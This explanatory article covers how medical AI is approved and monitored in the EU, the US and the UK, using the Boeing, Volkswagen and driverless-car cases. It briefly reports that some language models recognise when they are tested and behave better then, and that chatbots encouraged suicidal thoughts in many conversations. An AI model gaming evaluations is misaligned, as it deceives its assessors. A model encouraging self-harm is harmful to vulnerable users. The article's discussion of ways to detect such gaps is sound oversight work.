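The Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if device law requires an outside body, known as a notified body, to assess it, so devices that makers can self-declare are excluded. The notified body will check high-risk devices against device law and the Act together. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including software that ranks emergency calls, makers will check their own compliance with the Act, with no outside check before sale.

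Device companies wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. MedTech Europe (2026), their trade association, complained that machinery makers got such an arrangement after pressure from Germany but medical companies didn't. The European Commission will be able to switch off AI requirements that device law already covers, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The complaint about duplication is fair for risk management, which both laws require, but weaker for training data, which device law barely covers.

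Under the new dates, if a type of product is lawfully on sale before its deadline, the company can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company could therefore save money by launching its stroke tool in July 2028 and leaving its design unchanged, although patients might be better off with an improved version.

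### Chatbots without a declared medical purpose

Whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. Suppose two companies sell the same language model. One calls its product a symptom checker and may need approval. The other sells a general assistant with a notice that it doesn't replace a doctor, and probably needs no approval, even if people ask both products the same questions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product isn't for diagnosis or treatment.

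Many people ask general chatbots about health. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and Microsoft says its Copilot products answer 50 million health questions a day, according to Digital Health Insights.

Rules for every product that people use for medical advice would cover search engines too, and a company can't easily test a general assistant for every illness and kind of patient. But if regulators go only by the maker's statements, a disclaimer is enough to avoid review. They could instead look at how the maker designs and promotes the product. If a company invites people to upload their blood tests to its chatbot, the chatbot has a fairly clear medical use, even with a disclaimer.

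#### What the American and British regulators said

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper doesn't propose any rules. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI products count as devices, and formal policy could take years.

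For products that do count as devices, the FDA suggests judging risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong answer could cause. It doubts that its traditional method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs can work when users can type anything. It is considering an approach that partly resembles how doctors qualify. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes this as a set of benchmark tests followed by "clinical confirmation" of how the product performs.

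The company would fix the tests, the scoring and the pass marks in advance, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. Clinical confirmation could mean running the software on real patients' past questions, or running it silently in a clinic while doctors work as usual. It could also mean a prospective study, but the FDA doesn't suggest one for every product. Without one, the FDA might approve products with the weakness Bean and colleagues found, in which models did well alone but people using them did badly.

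The FDA would assess the finished product and not just the language model inside it. This is sensible because instructions, search tools and screen design all affect the advice people get. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could then cite. However, a device maker may have no way to make the developer submit a file or to stop the developer from changing the model later.

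Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal want a bigger change. In March 2026 they argued that device rules "are ill equipped" to judge generative AI in clinics (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They favour supervised practice and regular reassessment, as for human clinicians. Patel works for Google, which would have to follow the rules. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because a chatbot can give different advice to people who describe the same symptoms.

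More than 500 comments gave the FDA conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

On 6 October, the British government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations. The MHRA has promised a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them (*Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, said that month that "regulation must keep pace" with AI (*UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026*, 2026). At a conference in Boston on 20 October, American and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

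The MHRA doesn't currently regulate software as a medical device if its only purpose is to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. This rule is easy to apply but doesn't match the risk very closely, since a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could be as dangerous as bad advice.

The European Commission's AI Office will supervise systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, under the AI Act, with exceptions for some sectors. Giving the office this responsibility doesn't mean that anyone has checked the medical advice these systems give.

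### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Regulators delegate some checking because they can't employ enough specialists. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets certain employees of aircraft makers approve much of the work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

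Software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. At first it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA's specialists never learned of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result and didn't tell the agency.

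The delegated staff had the access and skill that an outside assessor often lacks, but they worked for a company in a hurry. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them reported perceiving undue pressure.

Delegation was only one of the causes, and aviation became very safe while regulators were using it. But the case suggests that a regulator should itself review any function that could destroy the aircraft, and review it again whenever the manufacturer changes it. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees can act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work.

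### Volkswagen and the emissions test

An independent test can also fail if the product behaves differently during the test. American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and then switched on the full emission controls. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

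The laboratory measurements of Volkswagen's cars were correct, so repeating them wouldn't have revealed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Their study for a non-profit research group cost less than $100,000. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year before it admitted the truth in September 2015. The EU has required road tests for new car models since 2017.

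Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better in an evaluation than in ordinary use.

Assessors can keep test cases secret and make them look like normal work, which makes it harder to hide differences between how a system behaves in tests and in daily use. They can also compare test results with results from daily use. A stroke tool that finds 90% of blockages in a test and 75% in hospitals may contain no deceptive software, but the assessor should still find out why the results differ.

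### An independent driving test in Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan have built a driving test that needs neither the manufacturer's help nor a fixed route. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reports a trial of the test on Autoware, a free driving system that is widely used in research but may be less capable than commercial ones.

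The first part resembles a driving test for people. It tests 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic, in dozens of situations each, and runs every situation three times. The researchers set the difficulty by how hard the car must brake. In the hardest situations, it must brake harder than about 99% of human drivers did in recordings of similar events. The car fails a skill if it collides even once.

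Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of runs where someone crossed elsewhere. It also failed the left turn, with collisions in fewer than 3% of runs. Each counts as one failed skill, so a buyer or regulator should look at collision rates as well as the number of passes. Some of the passes also came from extreme caution. When another car cut in, Autoware overreacted in 81% of cases, which could annoy passengers or cause a car behind to run into it.

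An earlier paper on the project, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gives a good reason to test ordinary driving skills. It cites research in which over 90% of driverless cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

#### Estimating a crash rate quickly

The second part of the test estimates how often the car would crash over whole trips in simulated traffic. Human drivers in the researchers' data crash about three times per million miles, so ordinary simulated driving would produce very few crashes. The researchers therefore use importance sampling: they make dangerous moves by other drivers more common in the simulation, then correct the estimated crash rate to account for the change.

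Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters on the road. If the simulation makes this happen in one of every ten, cutting in is 1,000 times too common, so each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is right on average, as long as the researchers know how often drivers really cut in this way.

Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Errors in the simulator would have to be enormous to explain a difference that large. Simulator errors would matter much more if the car were only 20% better or worse than a person. As a check, the researchers ran the simulation with only human-like drivers and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads. This is evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic, but it doesn't show that people would behave the same way around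 a driverless car.

The results apply to daytime driving without rain or snow, at up to 30 miles an hour. The researchers tested a Tesla on a real track on only two skills, and it passed both. They also found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. A laboratory can buy a Tesla without asking the company, but it would need Waymo's cooperation to test a Waymo. No American regulator requires a test like this before a driverless car goes on the road.

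### Checking how a system came about

People inside a company may know about problems that a test of the finished product misses, as Boeing's test pilot did. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a Carnegie Mellon University method for outsiders to examine both the product and the work behind it. The paper borrows the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting. In its terms, an audit looks mainly at results, usually after an organisation has started using the system, and checks where it breaks the rules. Assurance also looks at the process that produced the results, can start during design, and aims to help the organisation improve. Other researchers use the two words differently, and an audit can be part of assurance.

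The method has four parts:

- A chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring.
- Interview questions for everyone involved, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects.
- A scoring guide that compares the work and its results with good practice at each stage.
- A template for the final report, with recommendations.

An assessor of the stroke tool could ask emergency doctors how they respond to its alarms, and ask its developers whether anyone had raised concerns that are missing from the safety case.

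Kim and colleagues interviewed six experts and tried the method on two systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But they designed the method and ran both trials themselves, and neither system resembles a medical device or a driverless car. They don't claim to show that a better process causes better results. A stronger test would give several teams the same flawed system, have only some of them use the method, and count the faults each team found.

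Constructive assessors may get more honest answers than punitive ones because staff have less to fear from them, but they can also become too friendly with the client. For example, in 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it missed or tolerated the false accounts that later destroyed both firms. An AI assessor who also sells advice on fixing the system would have a similar reason to assess it leniently.

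### Remedies and their costs

One way to reduce this conflict is to stop the maker from choosing and paying its assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where companies normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and pollution is easier to measure twice than the quality of a safety case. Even so, most proposals for AI assessment have much weaker evidence behind them. Notified bodies could work in a similar way, but someone would have to run the fund, and companies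 could no longer pick the assessor who knows their technology best.

Secret tests are fairly cheap for some products. If two specialists each spend five minutes labelling a brain scan, 1,000 scans take about 170 hours in total. The laboratory would also need permission to use the scans and have to replace some of them regularly in case companies worked out what was in the set. A realistic simulator for driverless cars costs far more, but many companies could share it.

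Regulators could hire more specialists, though Elwell's estimate shows how expensive it would be to stop delegating altogether. Concentrating on the functions that can kill people would be cheaper. Outside assessors also need a legal right to see records and talk to staff, with rules to protect trade secrets.

The biggest drawback of a longer review may be delay. If a stroke tool would help ten patients a year at each of 100 hospitals, a review that takes three more months deprives 250 patients of that help. Now suppose one such tool in five is bad, harms as many patients as a good one helps, and stays in use for two years before anyone notices. Averaged over good and bad tools, the delay would deprive 200 patients per tool of help, while bad tools would harm 400 per tool if none were caught. The longer review is then worthwhile if it catches more than half of the bad tools. If hospitals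 could detect a bad tool within six months, the expected harm would fall to 100 patients per tool, and even catching every bad tool in review wouldn't justify the delay.

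## Monitoring after approval

An approval covers one version of a product, tested on certain patients and machines. All of these can change. A hospital may buy a scanner whose images are brighter than those the software learned from. Doctors who checked every alert in the first month may accept them unread or ignore them a year later. The mix of patients can also change quickly. In April 2020, COVID-19 patients set off so many false alerts that the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model.

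Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months. Post-market monitoring, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product in use, is meant to catch such declines sooner.

### What a monitoring system does

Suppose a hospital wants to monitor its stroke-warning tool. It starts by logging every scan, including those the software failed to process. Each entry records the time, the scanner, the patient's age and sex, the software version, the tool's answer and what the doctor did next. Without the software version, nobody can tell later whether a rise in errors began with an update.

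The hospital then has to find out which of the tool's answers were right. It can compare them with a specialist's final reading of the scan, which is usually available within a day or so, but that reading isn't fully independent if the specialist saw the tool's answer first. To find missed strokes, the hospital also has to look at patients the tool didn't flag. Checking a random sample of their scans finds few of these strokes. If the tool misses 4 strokes among 400 unflagged scans, a sample of 50 will contain an average of 0.5 missed strokes. It is more efficient to list every patient the hospital treated for a stroke and look up what the tool reported.

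For some tools, such as cancer screening software, it takes much longer to find out whether a result was correct. Treatment can also make a correct warning look wrong. If a warning leads doctors to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the warning is logged as a false alarm.

In the meantime, the hospital can track measures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the brightness of the images, the patients' ages and how often doctors overrule the tool. If the share of scans the tool flags jumps from 20% to 30%, the cause could be a faulty update or just more patients with strokes, so the jump is a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of harm.

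A good monitoring plan names the person who must respond to an alarm and sets a deadline. That person might first check for recording errors, then limit the tool to certain patients, go back to the previous version or switch it off. Switching off a useful tool because of a false alarm also harms patients, so the response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how serious the failures are.

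A hospital knows its own patients, but only the maker of an AI system can see results from many hospitals and repair the software. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants contracts between hospitals and makers to specify who controls which risks. According to HTN, the commission aims to ensure that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

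### Setting an alarm

Suppose the hospital uses the tool on 500 scans a month and it fails on 2% of them, the rate everyone accepted at approval. That averages 10 failures a month, but chance alone will produce 7 in some months and 14 in others. If the hospital sets an alarm at 16 or more failures a month, it will get a false alarm about once every 20 months.

If the failure rate rises to 3%, the average month has 15 failures, one below the alarm threshold. The alarm doesn't go off in 57% of months, and there is an 18% chance that it doesn't go off for three months in a row. By then, failures would have affected about 15 more patients than expected. Lowering the threshold to 14 would cut missed months to 36%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 13%, and staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

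Counting more cases works better. The hospital can add up several months, or ten similar hospitals can pool their figures.

| What the alarm counts | Failures expected at 2% | Failures expected at 3% | Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Rises to 3% missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hospital, one month | 10 | 15 | 16 | 5% | 57% |
| One hospital, six months | 60 | 90 | 74 | 4% | 4% |
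| Ten hospitals, one month | 100 | 150 | 117 | 5% | Under 1% |

Pooling detects the rise within a month if it happens at all ten hospitals, as it might after a bad update. Pooling works badly if the rise happens at only one hospital, perhaps because of a new scanner. The expected total is then 105 failures, and the pooled alarm sounds in only 13% of months, compared with 43% for that hospital's own alarm. But if all ten hospitals also keep their own alarms, at least one will sound falsely in nearly 40% of months.

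A cumulative chart lets one hospital notice a small, lasting rise without waiting for six months of data. Each month, the hospital subtracts 12 from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. Typical months keep the total near zero. Suppose the hospital then has 14, 15, 13, 15 and 15 failures. None of these months reaches 16, but the running total climbs to 2, 5, 6, 9 and 12. With a limit of 10, the chart would set off an alarm in the fifth month. The chart is slower to react to a sudden jump. One month with 20 failures would set off the monthly alarm but raise the total only to 8, so it makes sense to use both.

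None of these methods is much use for very rare failures. If the tool contributes to a death once in 5,000 scans, a hospital with 500 scans a month will see one such death every ten months on average. The hospital should investigate each death instead of waiting for a pattern.

### When the software changes

A new version of an AI model can be better on average and still do worse on some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, the software from the Swedish mammography trial, on 117,709 screening examinations from two Norwegian centres. Radiologists had read the mammograms between 2009 and 2018, so the researchers knew which women had turned out to have cancer. They counted how many examinations each version gave the top risk score of 10.

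| | Total | Top score from version 1.7 | Top score from version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 737 | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 3,071 | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All examinations | 117,709 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The newer version gave its top score to 47 more of the cancers found at screening, but radiologists had already found all of these without AI. The improvement matters most where the software replaces one of the two radiologists. AI could add most by detecting interval cancers, which the radiologists missed or which weren't yet visible, but the newer version did no better on these. It also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, which might make such false alarms harder to dismiss.

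The number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, because 23 rose to it and 24 fell from it. Another 11 cancers, which radiologists had found at screening, also lost the top score. In the Swedish trial, only mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, so under that system the update would have left each cancer that lost the top score with one reader instead of two.

The cancers that gained a top score also tended to be less dangerous. Among invasive cancers found at screening, those that gained a top score had a median diameter of 9 millimetres, and about half were of the least aggressive grade. Those that both versions scored 10 had a median diameter of 13 millimetres, and a third were of that grade. Finding more of the smaller, less aggressive cancers could therefore mean earlier treatment, more overdiagnosis or both. A hospital can run the same comparison on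 its own stored images before it installs an update.

#### Approving changes in advance

If every update needed a new review, companies might leave known faults in place to avoid the cost and delay. In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the product by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The first part of the plan describes the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from new makes of scanner. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test each version against set pass marks, and tell users about the changes. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

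If a new version passes the tests, the company can release it without another application. A change that fails the tests or isn't in the plan may need a new review. The law also says that a competitor seeking approval for a similar device can compare it only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions released under the plan. This limits the risk that small losses in accuracy will build up from one device to the next.

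The pass thresholds need as much thought as the margin in a non-inferiority trial. If a plan for Transpara had required each version to give the top score to at least as many interval cancers as the previous version, version 2.1 would have failed by a single cancer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the plan had covered only cancers found at screening, version 2.1 would have passed easily, whatever its results on interval cancers. The company also evaluates its own test results, so the FDA has to be willing to inspect the records.

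### Incident counts and exposure

A regulator has to monitor whole classes of product as well as single ones, and it often starts with reports of things that went wrong. The number of reports is a poor guide to danger. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that it combines three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

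If use triples while harm per use halves, reports will rise by 50% even though each use has become safer.

Their main example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The public needs to know both the number of conversations with bad responses, which rose by about two-thirds, and their share of the total, which fell from 60% to 33%.

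The figures in a public database of AI incidents, based mainly on news reports, were much more alarming. It had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI had also measured bad responses in "challenging" conversations, so the shares of 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary ones. The trend is more reliable than the totals but still uncertain. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the researchers' model gave a 59% chance that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, a 10% chance that the problem was escalating and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

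Driverless cars allow a better test, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and mileage, whereas federal crash reports lack mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the incident database from 2019 to early 2025. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The database recorded no more than four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

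The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the incidents. But the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't show that the cars became safer. The count alone isn't enough to judge safety, because it doesn't account for miles driven.

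The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents to national authorities. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how to analyse the data, and nobody has a duty to combine the incident reports or publish them. Regulators could fix much of the problem by asking companies to report how often a system is used as well as how many incidents it has.

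### Recalls and adverse-event reports

In August 2025, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of the 950 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA by November 2024 had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear this soon are more likely to have been missed in testing than to have come from slow changes in patients or equipment. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

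Still, the 6% figure doesn't measure a patient's risk. A recall can involve anything from a label correction to a dangerous error, and faults are less likely to be found in a device that few hospitals use.

Reports of harm are even harder to interpret. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database for reports on AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. They linked 943 reports to 823 devices, and nearly all of the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices may be very safe, or nobody may have recognised their errors. If both the software and the doctor miss a stroke, the hospital may record only the doctor's mistake.

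A high count of reports can also mislead. In February 2026, Reuters examined a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and at least 100 in the four years or so afterwards. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused injuries. Nobody can calculate whether problems became more common per operation without the number of operations in each period, but the increase is large enough to justify finding out.

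### The British plan

The commission's central proposal in September 2026 was to replace a single approval with supervision throughout a device's working life. Under staged authorisation, which the UK government compares to learner plates, healthcare providers that can show they are ready to use AI safely would be the first to use a new model. Makers would regularly report how their devices perform and disclose any decline. The public could look up a device's safety record, including any adverse incidents. The MHRA would have stronger powers, including the power to fine companies that break the rules.

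The commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. The commission's call for evidence found low awareness of the scheme and too few reports, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

Of the 761 people and organisations that responded to that call, 73% disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done about monitoring after sale. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the percentages don't represent the public or the health service as a whole. They also measure opinions, so they don't show that continuous monitoring would reduce harm to patients.

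#### Who would do the monitoring

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. Healthcare providers' ability to monitor products was also one of the main subjects of the National AI Commission's third meeting, according to its minutes. If a hospital uses 20 AI tools and each takes two hours a week to monitor, it needs one full-time employee who understands statistics, software and medicine. Small hospitals would probably have to share such a person or rely on the tools' makers.

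Having a clinician approve each decision isn't an adequate substitute for monitoring, because this oversight can become superficial, as ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Some tools are also spreading before their risks are clear. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has begun to examine software that listens to hospital consultations and writes notes, and says its safety implications are "not fully understood" (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026).

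The government has accepted the recommendations but may not carry all of them out. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that ministers committed to "exploring" staged authorisation, so they could still decide against it. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, the problem the American change plans address. A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

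#### The AI Airlock

The MHRA has been testing ways to regulate AI devices through the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which it works with companies on real products under supervision to find out where the rules don't fit. The pilot included a system from Newton's Tree that monitors other AI tools for changes in performance. Haris Shuaib, the company's chief executive, says its daily work in the NHS has shown that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Newton's Tree has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells monitoring, but the mammography comparison gives the claim some independent support.

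A second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 (GMJ News, *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox*, 2026). The third, which opened for applications in October, will concentrate on monitoring devices after sale and managing them safely throughout their lives (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). In November the MHRA announced a separate sandbox for digital mental health products. Because a sandbox involves only a handful of volunteers, it can show that a proposed rule is workable but not how well the rule would work on companies that want to avoid it.

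### Monitoring as an excuse for weak evidence

A regulator that expects to monitor a product may accept less evidence before approving it. Harvey observes that Britain, the EU and the United States all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. He thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only with proper enforcement and funding.

Cancer drugs give some idea of what can go wrong. The FDA can approve a drug early based on a surrogate measure, such as shrinking tumours, if the company then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. In 2024, a Harvard study followed up 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. More than five years after approval, trials had confirmed a benefit in overall survival or quality of life for only 20. Meanwhile, patients and insurers had paid for the other drugs, some of which may not have helped.

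Monitoring also can't replace a trial, because it usually compares a product with its own past. If the stroke tool has never helped anyone, its failure rate can stay at 2% for years without triggering an alert. To learn whether patients do better with the tool, somebody has to compare them with similar patients treated without it.

Staged release can provide a comparison group if the regulator plans it from the start. If 20 hospitals are ready to use a new tool but the first stage has room for only ten, the regulator can choose the ten by lottery and use the others as a fair control group, at little extra cost. If the keenest hospitals go first instead, the effect of the tool will be hard to separate from the effect of having keen staff.

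The first stage should also be small. Suppose the tool has a hidden fault that seriously harms one patient in 5,000. If the whole country adopts it and uses it on 500,000 patients a year, it would harm about 100 in the first year. A first stage of 2,000 patients would harm 0.4 on average. But there is a 67% chance that none of those 2,000 patients would be seriously harmed, so a first stage without serious harm doesn't show that the tool is safe enough for everyone. The second stage might cover 20,000 patients, enough to expect about four cases of serious harm, and the tool would go into general use only after that.

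Even a small first stage exposes patients to risk, so before it begins, the maker should have to show that the tool works on scans from hospitals that weren't involved in building it, and that doctors can use it properly. Patients should know that the tool is still on trial.

The regulator also has to be willing to end the trial. Once hospitals have reorganised their work around a tool, withdrawing it is expensive and unpopular, even if the evidence is disappointing. One solution is for the first authorisation to expire on a fixed date unless the maker has met targets the regulator set in advance. A company that is slow to collect evidence would then lose its market, whereas the makers of many of the cancer drugs kept theirs.
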